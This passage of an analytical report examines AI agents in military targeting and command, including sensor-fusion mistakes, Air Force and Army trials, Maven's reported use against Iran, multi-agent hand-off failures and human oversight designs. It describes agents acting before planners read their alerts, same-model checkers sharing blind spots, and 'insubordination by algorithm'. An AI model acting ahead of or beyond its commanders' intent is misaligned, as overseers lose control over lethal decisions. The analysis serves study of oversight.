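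This calculation assumes that the reports are independent. If the coast-watcher wrote the message after seeing the drone's video, the message adds no evidence, and the right figure is still 47%. An agent that reads the message might notice the words "as seen on the feed" and discount the report. It might overlook those words, or the coast-watcher might have left them out.

### Fusion by fixed rules and fusion by an agent

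Anduril's Lattice is a public example of software that fuses data in fixed steps. It connects drones, cameras, radars and weapons, converts their data into a common format and gives the operator a single picture. According to the company's description, quoted in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026), Lattice also ranks information by importance, recommends sending a drone when data are poor and passes tasks to connected machines. Lattice uses AI for some of this work, but Davidovic finds no public evidence that an agent built on a language model is at its core. As far as she knows, it relies on structured pipelines, in which programmers decide beforehand how to convert each input, which reports to compare and what should trigger an alert.

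A radar might measure a vehicle at 45 miles an hour while a camera tracker measures it at 38. Under fixed rules, an engineer must have specified in advance how far the two readings can differ and still count as one vehicle. Davidovic expects an agent could work this out from the context, the sensors' delays and their viewing angles. An agent could also accept a goal that nobody had programmed. In her example, a commander says a hostage may be in one of several trucks, and the agent finds that three cameras have picked up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes.

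Davidovic probably makes the older software sound cruder than it is. She supposes it would display the sensor output with the highest confidence, perhaps with a count of the sensors that agreed. But engineers have had better methods since 1960, when Rudolf Kalman published a filter that weights each measurement by its expected error. For two speed readings, such a filter needs far less computing than a language model and is easier to check.

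An agent's main advantages are that it can read free text and choose what to ask next. Both create new ways to make mistakes. Three cameras that film the same blue cloth provide only one clue, so a model that reports "three sources agree" has made the same mistake as in the orchard. Failures are also harder to reproduce, because an agent may query different sources on a second run, whereas fixed rules always give the same answer for the same inputs.

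Davidovic concludes that armed forces can't currently justify using such agents for fusion or battle management in lethal operations, because the agents take over the initiative and interpretation that human judgement requires. The orchard example illustrates her concern, because the officer sees "78%" on the screen, but it was the agent that decided to treat the coast-watcher as an independent witness.

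### From identification to assessment

At 47%, the officer can't treat the vehicle as a launcher. Identifying it requires evidence that distinguishes a launcher from a lorry, such as visible launch rails, and in the Army's trials a person makes that judgement. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, describes AI models that nominate targets and a commander who reviews the information before deciding whether to order fire. An agent could assemble the evidence by comparing the new video with earlier sightings. But the wording of its goal may skew the search. If told to find launchers, it may look only for signs of one and never check whether the orchard's owner keeps lorries of the same length.

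Lattice can recommend a drone flight to get another look, while an agent with the right permissions could redirect a drone before the officer asked. But drones are scarce and can't stay up for long. At Ivy Sting 2, wind and an altitude of almost 6,000 feet cut the useful flight time of the Army's medium-range drones to between 30 and 40 minutes, according to the U.S. Army press transcript *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). If the agent sends the only available drone to the orchard, a second launcher may use the road unseen.

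The new video shows launch rails, and the officer identifies the vehicle as a launcher. Software can now match a weapon to it from tables of range, accuracy and stock. An agent could add facts from elsewhere, such as the weather forecast or an aircraft's fuel, if it recognises that they matter. In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, published by the defence news site The War Zone, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gives an example of what went wrong in one Air Force experiment: pairing an infrared-guided weapon with a target without considering cloud.

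The staff must also estimate how many civilians the strike could hurt. In simplified form, software draws the weapon's danger radius, checks the area against a list of protected sites, and multiplies the number of people in each building by their chance of injury or death. The packing shed is sixty metres from the launcher. The database lists it as empty at night, so the estimate is zero. If twenty-five people displaced by the fighting are sleeping there, each with a 30% chance of being hurt, the estimate should be 7.5. An agent could find an aid group's message that mentions them, or it could stop searching once the database returns an answer. Buildings do change use; for example, Al-Monitor (2026) cites media reports that a school hit by US forces on the first day of the war with Iran occupied a former military complex.

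The agent then recommends three options: fire two rockets now, wait twelve minutes for an armed drone with a smaller warhead, or keep watching. Each earlier judgement now appears as a single figure. Unless the display shows the source and date of every figure, the officer can't tell that "zero civilians" came from an old database entry or that nobody has looked at the shed.

Once the officer approves an option, current software carries the order and tracks its progress. *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026) describes the Army's version, in which a fire support officer sends the mission to the guns and can follow it to the end. An agent could keep checking the facts after approval and call for a halt if people came out of the shed. Without such a check, the approval rests on what the officer saw minutes earlier, and the launcher may have driven off since.

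For the strike itself, software converts the target's position into instructions for the weapon. A fixed program suits this better than an agent because the calculation never changes. Errors can still enter when data pass between systems. In February 2026, Breaking Defense reported that an Army howitzer had fired on a target using Marine Corps data, and it described such integration between services as historically very difficult.

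After the strike, a drone films the result. At Ivy Sting 2, a Ghost-X drone streamed video for automated damage assessment in real time, according to a supplier's account in ASDNews, *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025). An agent could compare the new pictures with the old ones and either cross the launcher off the list or propose a second strike. If smoke hides the orchard and the agent records the launcher as destroyed when it has escaped, the planning agent at the operational headquarters will count one launcher too few and may recommend sailing the convoys with less protection.

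### DASH: speed and validity in simulated battles

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments provide the most detailed public measurements of these steps. In each round, developers spent about two weeks in Las Vegas working with military battle managers, building tools for one function and trying them in a simulated battle. Official accounts of the three rounds held in 2025 appear in Henley's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), the Pentagon's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, and Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

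| | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible and permissible against an object | Match a weapon to a target | Build a course of action |
| Development teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Speed | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Under 10 seconds | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
| Quantity | Three times as many valid solutions | 30 times as many options | Not stated |
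| Correctness | Errors "on par" with people's | Accuracy "on par" with people's | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

The gains in speed are large in every round, but part of the April gain may come from practice, because battle managers first fought a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. A group that fought both scenarios without the software would have shown how much people improve the second time.

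The July figures are inconsistent. According to the official release, the software produced thirty times as many options as the human team, but Claude told The War Zone that it produced ten options to the team's three, in about eight seconds compared with the team's sixteen minutes. The accounts may describe different tools, since two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about twenty problems, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent sixteen minutes reading 300 solutions would have about three seconds for each.

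A long list of options is useful only if nearly all of them are sound, or if something other than the officer can filter out the bad ones. According to the release, 70% of the options from one July tool were valid, and its developers could have raised that to over 90% with a single change. At 70%, a list of 300 would contain 90 bad options.

September's 97% score is the most favourable published result on correctness, but the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The score is for the best tool, whose developers had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that it could use them. The human participants had about twenty pages to read and an hour to solve problems outside their usual training, and at least one had no experience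 of electronic warfare, so their 48% is a poor guide to how experienced staff perform on familiar work. The result does show that software can retain a long briefing that people under pressure forget.

The September experiment is weaker evidence that developers had fixed the problem with cloud, because the simulation couldn't fully represent weather. The organisers introduced it by hand, as events such as airfield closures and delays. The experiment also covered only one of the thirteen steps that the Air Force lists for producing an executable plan.

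A later round used an Air Force Research Laboratory "orchestrator," a government-owned interface that connects competing companies' programs. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes the arrangement but gives no performance figures. All the DASH figures come from the Air Force or its officers, and the official accounts do not say how many of the tools were agents.

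### Ivy Sting: real guns and a known target

The Army's Ivy Sting exercises took place outdoors, with live artillery. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado used them to develop a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control, which combines radios, computers, data and applications. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) reports an agreement under which Anduril leads the prototype's shared data layer and uses Lattice and Palantir's Foundry to link it from the front line to the cloud.

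In September 2025 the division fired one round from one gun at a target reported by one observer. *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*, a company account in Defence Industry Europe, claims that the new system fired faster and more reliably than older ones. By November the division had three guns, a drone and the models trained on hulks. When a reporter asked how much target recognition had sped up the process, the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said he had no measurement. According to the U.S. Army transcript, he also said that the test involved one target, whose position the staff roughly knew, and that a person still looked at it before anyone fired.

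Joseph Welch, who led the project, argued at the same press call that recognition saves time even when it is wrong, because soldiers can quickly reject a false target. This is plausible for a handful of alerts, but on the coast road, where 85 of every hundred alerts would be false, rejecting them would become a separate job, and a tired soldier might reject a real launcher. Neither official gave a false-alarm rate.

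The series led to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise in the California desert in July 2026 with about 10,000 soldiers. The Army then declared the system ready to spread to other units. Its announcement, *Army leaders* (2026), credits the system with shortening the kill chain but doesn't give a figure. DefenseScoop's independent report, *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), was more mixed. It drew on four days at the exercise and dozens of interviews. Soldiers found the live location tracking and some AI applications useful, but hardware overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications lacked data they needed.

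Borgeson (2026) reports in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that more than 100 assessors recorded results at the exercise. The Army may therefore have the measurements that its announcement left out.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System, on which Agent Network builds, has had the largest combat test. US forces used it in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, describes how Central Command in Florida plans strikes. The intelligence staff keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, along with lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that forces must not hit. A specialist matches munitions to targets. Other staff turn the results into a war plan and then into orders for aircraft, usually two days ahead. Maven speeds up each stage, and can itself generate a target,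 recommend a weapon and assess the damage.

Anthropic's language model Claude reportedly worked inside Maven. According to a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources and quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, Maven with Claude suggested and ranked hundreds of targets and supplied their coordinates. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also attributes the claim to press reports. These reports don't establish whether Claude chose its own searches as an agent or answered analysts' requests one at a time.

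Most official figures concern speed and volume. Matei and Reed cite public reports that Maven cut the time needed to process satellite images for strike recommendations from twelve hours to under a minute. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools did in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that people always made the final decision to shoot. DefenseScoop notes that he didn't identify the tools. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, which averages about 340 a day.

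Outside analysts also emphasise the pace. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's total at more than 1,000 targets, which it calls ten times what was possible before Maven. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, found that the United States and Israel declared more targets in the first 100 hours than the campaign against Islamic State did in its first six months. Airwars made the comparison independently, but it used the governments' own figures.

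None of these figures shows how much Maven contributed. The pace of a campaign also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available, and much of a first day's target list may have been ready before the war. A count of targets struck also doesn't show how many the staff had identified correctly.

Published test results on accuracy are less favourable. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and it did worse outside the desert settings that dominated its training data. The version used in 2026 may be better, but Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its wartime performance. A system that is much faster but less accurate than an analyst can still help decide where the analyst should look. Using its output directly in a strike option would be more dangerous.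 Agents that search continuously would also produce many more possible targets for people to check.

### Ukraine's Delta and the Chinese case

Ukraine's Delta began as a digital map and is now a cloud-based system for all of the country's armed forces. Two of its tools cover the early part of the kill chain. Avengers detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once, and Vezha processes drone footage so analysts can identify and classify what it shows. A targeting module handles strike requests.

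Matei and Reed illustrate the process with a brigade intelligence officer near Bakhmut whose screen shows only enemy markers, threat levels and confidence scores. The software flags a halted armoured column and marks its location as a possible artillery staging point. The officer requests a strike without consulting the full video or the underlying reports. Meanwhile, analysts at higher headquarters see signs of a flank attack in the wider pattern.

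Matei and Reed favour this division of information, but an officer with the same display in the orchard case would have seen a launcher marker at 78% and had no way to discover that two of the three reports had the same origin. The paper gives no error rates for Delta's tools, and nothing it describes requires a language-model agent. Its best evidence concerns compatibility. At a NATO exercise in July 2024, Delta worked with fifteen command-and-control systems from ten countries.

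The Chinese doctrine that Jensen and Strohmeyer used gives opposing forces reason to expect attacks on their data networks, but it does not show how well China's own battle management software performs.

### When the link to headquarters fails

At Ivy Sting 2, the drone's video went to the cloud, and the people using the recognition models downloaded it from there. If jamming had cut the connection, the models would have had no video to process. A unit may also cut the link itself to avoid being located. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, warns in an article on AI advisers for battlegroup commanders that any data link that transmits can give away the commander's position.

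The American division deals with this problem by carrying computers with it. Bailey and Walker describe an armoured vehicle that served as a hub during Ivy Mass, the division's large exercise in May 2026. Other vehicles connected to the hub, which ran applications locally when links were poor. A team playing the enemy attacked the network with jamming and cyber operations. The division had already practised against jammers in February, according to Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026).

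However, a vehicle can't carry a data centre, which limits the size of the language model it can run on board. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters (the values it learned in training) multiplied by the space each one takes up. At half a byte each, a model with 400 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes, and one with 8 billion needs four. A computer in a command vehicle might be able to run only the smaller one. Power and heat are also constraints. At Capstone 6, soldiers kept some antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects, told Heininger that storage and computing hardly constrain AI at the strategic level, but that the situation is entirely different for soldiers at the front.

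Small losses in reliability add up when an agent takes many steps. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, a large model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete ten steps without error in 82% of cases, while a smaller model that gets each step right 95% of the time would do so in 60%. A smaller model therefore needs shorter tasks, and ordinary programs should do as much of the work as possible, including the range calculations and weapon tables. The Army also wants soldiers and developers to be able to fine-tune models in the field by training them further on local examples. This may help a small model recognise the vehicles in one area, but if there are few examples, it may also learn features found only in those examples.

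No model, large or small, can make up for missing information. Suppose the island battery loses its connection at 02:40. The drone still sends video by direct radio, and the local agent still has its weapon tables and its copy of the list of protected sites. But it can no longer get reports from the listening station, check whether the armed drone is free, or receive the aid group's message about the packing shed if that arrives at 02:55. The agent should drop the option that depends on the armed drone and mark the civilian estimate with the time of its last update. If the officer needs a superior's approval to fire, the officer has to wait unless that superior delegated the decision beforehand.

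The officer may then have to work without the agent. Commanders in the field, like planning staffs, risk getting out of practice, a problem The Cove's article calls "cognitive debt". Switching the agent off halfway through an exercise could help measure this. The Army is still developing its ability to simulate failing networks, though. The officer in charge of simulation at Capstone 6 told Borgeson he hoped to have a fuller model of such effects by the next experiment.

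## How orders and reports would pass between agents at different levels

In the strait campaign so far, the planning agent at the operational headquarters and the agent in the battery's command vehicle have worked separately, and officers have passed results between them. Armed forces could also link the agents directly, so that a change at one headquarters would reach the others within seconds. But each agent would then work partly from text that another agent had written and perhaps no person had read.

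Richard and colleagues describe such an arrangement in one of their illustrative scenarios. A coordination system serves strategic, operational and tactical commands at once. It turns broad objectives from the top into specific guidance for the levels below, divides resources among them and picks out events at the front that higher commanders need to know. It adjusts priorities as the campaign develops, without waiting for any headquarters to ask. Subagents at each level exchange information in ordinary prose through the orchestrator.

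A structured message has fixed fields, so software can refuse to send one if the "civilian use" field is empty. A written summary can include an explanation that the system's designers didn't anticipate, but it can also drop an explanation and still read well.

Advocates say that linking agents across levels of command would bring large gains. *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer, 2025) describes tactical agents that compile losses and ammunition use and send them, with recommendations, to agents at higher headquarters before any person notices a shortage. Two of its three authors work for Scale AI. The article opens with a fictional night in an operations centre, where a logistics agent spots odd commodity prices and an intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive. A planning agent nevertheless runs more simulations. About three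 minutes later, it alerts the human planners and at the same moment prompts strategic-level agents to start national countermeasures. The article presents this as a success, although the countermeasures begin before the planners have had time to read the alert.

### A warehouse on the quay

In this invented example, relief ships will need a small harbour on the hostile coast as soon as the fighting stops, so the theatre commander orders the force to keep it usable. The table follows the order down to the rocket battery on the island, and then a report about one building.

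| Hand-off | Wording passed on | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Theatre commander to theatre agent | "Keep the harbour usable so that relief ships can unload within a week" | Nothing |
| Theatre agent to operational agent | "Prevent the enemy from closing the harbour with mines" | The relief ships and the need to unload |
| Operational agent to tactical agent | "Locate mine stores near the harbour and propose strikes" | The harbour as a thing to protect |
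| Analyst to intelligence subagent | "Warehouse 4 may hold mines. A food cooperative rented it in spring. Check whether civilians still use it" | Nothing |
| Intelligence subagent to operational agent | "Warehouse 4: possible mine store, civilian use unconfirmed" | The cooperative and the request to check |
| Operational agent to tactical agent | "Warehouse 4: mine store" | All doubt |

The analyst had watched drone footage of men carrying long crates into the building. The intelligence subagent had to fit forty such reports on one page. Its wording, "civilian use unconfirmed", is accurate but sounds less like a reason for caution than the analyst's note did. The operational agent then drew up a list of sites that gave only the name, type and position of each.

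At 14:10 the battery's agent matches a weapon to the warehouse and sends a strike option back up. Because the battery proposed the strike, the watch officer at the operational headquarters assumes it has looked at the building with its own drone. The battery's officer assumes the intelligence staff ruled out civilian use before the warehouse went on the list. Theatre staff see the option in a summary and assume both checks took place. They also expect the list of protected sites to catch any mistake, but that list covers hospitals, schools and registered shelters, and nobody has ever registered a food store.

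Nobody has looked at the warehouse since the morning. The strike would also bring down the only crane on the quay, which the relief ships need in order to unload.

### How the meaning changed on the way

The purpose of the order disappeared because each agent rewrote the message for the next task. A battery can search for mine stores without knowing about relief ships, so a summary written for the battery leaves the ships out. Each rewrite in the table is defensible compared with the line above it, and only someone who compares the last line with the first can see the error.

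Such a comparison is harder during a campaign, when priorities also change for good reasons. Richard and colleagues point out that a new priority based on fresh intelligence looks the same from outside as one based on a misreading of the commander's intent. Both lead to new tasks at the levels below, and those tasks look equally legitimate.

One remedy is to send the commander's original words along with every task derived from them. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain in which each agent receives the original request and everything earlier agents have written. Later agents can then refine the work, but the accumulated text also carries early factual errors forward. In the harbour example, the battery's agent would have read about the relief ships and might have questioned the strike, but it would also have received the false label "mine store" if the earlier text included it.

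Expressions of doubt are easily dropped from a report because they take up words and seldom change the next step. An agent may also pass on a conclusion as if somebody had observed it. Richard and colleagues give the example of a system that maintains the common operating picture, the shared display of where everything is believed to be, from one watch to the next. It hands over its own inferences mixed with the observations, so the relieving officer can't tell which are which. "Mine store" is also an inference, drawn from the crates the drone saw.

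*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar failure in a real test. Agents worked in sequence on a forecast, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another case, agents criticised one another's answers, and those in the minority gave up their view under pressure to agree. These are single case studies, so they show that the failures occur but not how often.

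The harbour's strike option also creates false confirmation. Suppose the analyst would have put the chance of mines at 50%. The operational agent treats the battery's proposal as a new report that is three times as likely to arrive if the warehouse holds mines as if it doesn't, and raises the estimate to 75%. The theatre agent then treats the operational headquarters' endorsement in the same way and raises the estimate to 90%. In the orchard case, one agent made the same mistake, but a person could at least have read the two reports side by side. Here the duplicates come from different headquarters and look like agreement between them.

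In the harbour, a record of which message came from which would show that all three levels were relying on one drone flight, though someone would still have to find out what was in the crates. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, inserted a single false statement into teams of agents and found that it could lead to widespread failure. They then added a layer of software that tracks where each message came from. This stopped the error from taking over the final result in at least 89% of runs.

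### Conflicting plans and unplanned changes in who decides

Agents at different levels can also make plans that are each sound but conflict when carried out. A logistics agent at theatre level might book a relief ship into the berth beside Warehouse 4 for the next morning while the battery's agent is preparing to destroy the warehouse. The theatre plan may change once a day and the battery's every few minutes, so either agent can be working from an outdated version of the other's plan.

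*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on where human judgement must remain in autonomous systems, notes that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed. For example, the battery's agent reports a gap in drone coverage, and the operational agent sends a second drone to the harbour. The battery's agent sees that the harbour now has two drones and releases its own. The operational agent, which counts the harbour as covered, then recalls the second, leaving the harbour with no drone even though both agents followed sensible rules.

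Human staffs prevent some of these collisions through informal conversations that no procedure records. For example, the officer planning the strike and the officer planning the ship's arrival may eat in the same tent and notice the conflict as they talk. Richard and colleagues observe that these informal checks are lost when an orchestrator takes over the coordination between staff sections.

They locate such changes with the scheme of Alberts and Hayes. All three of its dimensions have shifted in the harbour, although no commander ordered a reorganisation:

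| Dimension | Before the agents | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what | An officer decides whether a doubtful building goes on the strike list | The operational agent decides when it shortens the entry |
| Who communicates with whom | The battery's officer can ring the analyst | Messages go through the orchestrator, and the analyst doesn't know who uses the report |
| Who knows what | The doubt travels with the people who discussed it | The doubt remains in a report that no decision-maker has opened |

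The most serious change is in decision rights. A system that reorders priorities across echelons is doing the control part of command and control, and according to Richard and colleagues, it acquires the right to do so by default. A commander could deliberately allow an agent to drop low-value sites from a list and withdraw that permission if it went badly, but couldn't withdraw a permission they didn't know they had given.

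The new flow of information may also move decisions to higher levels of command. Once theatre staff can see each of the battery's options within minutes, a general may start choosing among them. The battery's officer, who is nearest the harbour, may then learn to wait for the general's choice and would have less say in what happens there.

### The arithmetic of a long chain

Small error rates add up over many hand-offs, just as they do over the many steps of a single agent. A hand-off is correct if nothing the receiver needs has been lost or altered. If the harbour order and the reports about it go through twenty hand-offs in a day, each is correct 98% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

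If a checker compares each message with its source and corrects 80% of the errors, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 2% to 0.4% per hand-off. The chance that a message passes through 20 hand-offs without an uncorrected error then rises from about 67% (0.98²⁰) to about 92% (0.996²⁰).

That calculation assumes the checker is no worse at catching the errors this model tends to make than at catching any others. A checker built on the same model may well be worse at catching them. If the model reads "civilian use unconfirmed" as "nobody has seen any civilians", a second copy will probably read it that way too, and approve the shorter wording. Let *c* be the share of errors that come from misreadings both copies share. If the checker misses all of these and catches 80% of the rest, it catches 0.8 × (1 − *c*) of the total.

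| Checker | Errors caught | Uncorrected errors per hand-off | All 20 hand-offs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | 67% |
| No shared blind spots (*c* = 0) | 80% | 0.4% | 92% |
| Half of errors shared (*c* = 0.5) | 40% | 1.2% | 79% |
| Nine-tenths of errors shared (*c* = 0.9) | 8% | 1.84% | 69% |

The values of *c* are assumptions. Richard and colleagues warn that agents built on one or two underlying models can fail together for the same reason, but they do not measure how much a model's errors overlap with those of a checker that uses the same model. They also note that checks at each hand-off can catch malformed or out-of-range content but not a well-formed statement that is wrong. For example, "Warehouse 4: mine store" would pass. Using a checker from a different supplier, or a conventional program that refuses to delete any entry marked as doubtful, might reduce *c*. A person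 who goes back to the video does not share the model's blind spots in reading the summary, but can check only a few entries this way.

Checkers also flag some good hand-offs by mistake. One that wrongly flags 5% of them would raise about one false alarm per chain, three times the number of real errors it catches, and busy staff may start to ignore it.

The independence assumption is also too simple because errors probably cluster. One ambiguous phrase can mislead several agents in succession. Fewer than one chain in three would then go wrong, but in those that did, agents at several levels would make the same mistake. Some errors are also harmless, and later agents may correct others.

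### What researchers have measured

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of such failures. It examined seven systems in which language-model agents work together, mostly on programming, mathematics and general office tasks, and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. Experts first analysed 150 records of agents at work and sorted the failures into fourteen types. The published version applies these types to more than 1,600 records.

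The fourteen types of failure fall into three groups, and the harbour case includes one from each. The list format had no place to record doubt, which is a fault in the system's design. The intelligence subagent withheld information the next agent needed, which is misalignment between agents. Nobody compared the strike option with the theatre order, which is a gap in verification. In one trial, adding a verification step raised the success rate by 15.6%. Even if the best of the seven systems gained that many percentage points, it would still fail about a quarter of the time.

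These systems ran on models of the GPT-4 generation, and today's models are far more capable. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better models remove the problem. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, giving each the same tools, prompts and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. But on a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss partly to having to condense what one agent knows into a message for another.

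Teams helped less when the models were stronger. Once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks in a test, adding agents tended to make the results worse. A software company may therefore be better off with one good agent. An armed force can't merge its echelons so easily, because they exist to divide authority as well as work, but it can choose which jobs to spread across them. Searching hours of harbour video is easy to divide among agents, while turning the theatre order into tasks is more like the planning game.

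Kim and colleagues also found that mistakes multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked separately with nobody checking them, compared with 4.4 times in teams with a central coordinator. These figures measure the extra trouble that coordination failures leave in the agents' working records, not the number of wrong answers. They still support checking results at the point where they are combined. The study's statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in performance, though it picked the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations held back for testing.

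*MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, classified about 75% of the failures it recorded as silent, meaning that the agents finished with a plausible answer and no error signal. A watch officer who relies on error alerts would miss these failures.

A correct final answer can also hide an error made along the way. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions with and without an inserted error and compared each agent's messages. They tested six ways of organising a team, including a sequence and a hierarchy. An agent that received the false claim might adopt, revise or reject it, and different mixtures of these responses could lead to the same final answer. A headquarters that only counted good and bad strike options would therefore not learn which hand-off had nearly led to a bad one.

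Their remedy is to measure each agent's response separately and use the results to predict how errors will spread through the team. The predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual outcomes, against 0.47 for a method that did not measure agents individually. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent identified as the weak point raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and increased the amount of text processed by 16%. In the harbour example, the same approach might identify the step that produces the site list as the weak point, and the staff could attach the analyst's full report there instead of adding a checker at every step.

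The percentages from these studies are weak evidence of how often a military chain would fail. The studies used tasks with known answers, but in war nobody may ever establish what a destroyed warehouse contained. Yu and colleagues based their questions largely on encyclopedia articles and other reference texts, and inserted the errors themselves. In an armed force, officers would read some of the messages between agents, and an enemy might write others. The findings about how chains fail apply better to military use, because compressed messages, unchecked upstream claims and silent failures can occur whatever the subject. Kim and colleagues also found that the same arrangements remained preferable when they tried newer models.

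### Comparison with mission command

Armies have long passed intent through chains of fallible people. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. They interpret the order and may get it wrong. A tired captain could have shortened the warehouse entry just as the agent did. A chain of twenty people who are each right 98% of the time would also finish without error only 67% of the time.

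A 2026 essay on the American defence commentary site War on the Rocks concludes from the likeness that the Pentagon should command agents as subordinates instead of using them as tools. Its author, who has led military cyber missions, runs dozens of agents on computers at home. They look for underpriced AI hardware and buy it within his stated intent, even when he is unreachable. He wants commanders to judge what an agent can do by its record on real tasks, as they would judge a soldier by his qualifications, and to keep the intent they give it within those limits.

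The author acknowledges that the records are uneven. One recent model succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person thirty hours, but failed twice on a task that takes ten seconds. A commander can usually assume that an officer who plans landings well can also read a site list, but that assumption is unsafe with an agent. The basement is also a low-risk place for a trial, since the author writes the intent and sees the results himself, and he loses only a graphics card if the intent is misunderstood.

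Mission command includes several protections against misreading. US Army orders state the intent of the commander two levels up, so the battery's officer would have read about the relief ships. Subordinates also explain their plan back to the commander before they carry it out. Agents could follow both practices. Copying the theatre order into every task would take almost no effort. The explanation is a less reliable check when it comes from a language model, which can restate the purpose fluently and still leave it out of the next message.

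People can also question an order that makes them uneasy. A lieutenant who knows the harbour may ask why anyone would save it by blowing up the quay. Twenty officers bring more varied experience to an order than twenty copies of the same model, though officers from the same schools also share assumptions, which narrows the difference. The War College students, for example, all left out Taiwan.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) judges that agent teams often fail in the same ways as human teams, but that these failures can be more common because language models process information differently from people. This is an expert assessment, not a count of failures. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, published by the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) worry about "insubordination by algorithm", in which agents do something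 nobody programmed or foresaw and so exceed the commander's intent. The phrase doesn't fit the harbour case, where each agent followed the message it received.

A person appointed to a post becomes answerable for what happens there, but an agent does not. The War on the Rocks essay acknowledges this large difference and therefore argues that human commanders should own all the risk, but that does not settle who would answer for the warehouse.

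Agents do have some advantages over a human chain. They can attach the analyst's full report to every later message, and software can keep every version of every summary. Staff could then find the hand-off at which the cooperative was dropped from the summaries, where a human headquarters would have to rely on people's memories. Experiments are needed to show whether these advantages outweigh the shared blind spots. Kim and colleagues did not test this, because they compared teams of agents with single agents rather than with human staffs. An exercise could give the same order and the same forty reports to a human staff and to a chain of agents, and count how many of the analysts' doubts reach the officer who has to approve the strike.

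## Ways of keeping human authority over the agents

The strike on Warehouse 4 has reached the watch officer at the operational headquarters as a proposal, so the officer can still stop it. According to Richard and colleagues, a supervisor is an effective control only if they understand how the system behaves, know what is happening, and have the authority and enough time to intervene. The watch officer has the authority, but doesn't know that an agent dropped the analyst's question about the food cooperative, and may not have time to find out.

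Designers have six main ways to keep such decisions under human control, and a real system would combine several. Some interrupt the agent while it works. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that close monitoring during the work takes away the autonomy that makes an agent worth having, and proposes instead control before the agent acts and inspection afterwards.

### Approval before action

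Under this arrangement the software prepares a step and waits for review. As *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes, it shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The pause can come early or late. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes previewing the whole plan from confirming a single step, and confirmation suits steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or unusual. In the harbour case, a preview might have shown the officer that the force was about to bomb the quay it was meant to protect, before the battery's agent had matched a weapon to the warehouse.

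The main drawback is delay. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of 40 an hour, and one officer needs a minute for each on average. The standard formula for a single queue then gives an average time from request to decision of 1/(60 − 40) of an hour, or three minutes. At 55 requests an hour, the average rises to twelve minutes, even though the officer still has a little spare time.

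*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests a way to reduce the delay caused by waiting for a decision. The software holds only the steps that depend on the decision, continues with the rest, and checks the held steps against current data before releasing them. While the strike is on hold, the agent could continue searching the coast for mines, but it would hold any ship movement that depends on the warehouse being destroyed.

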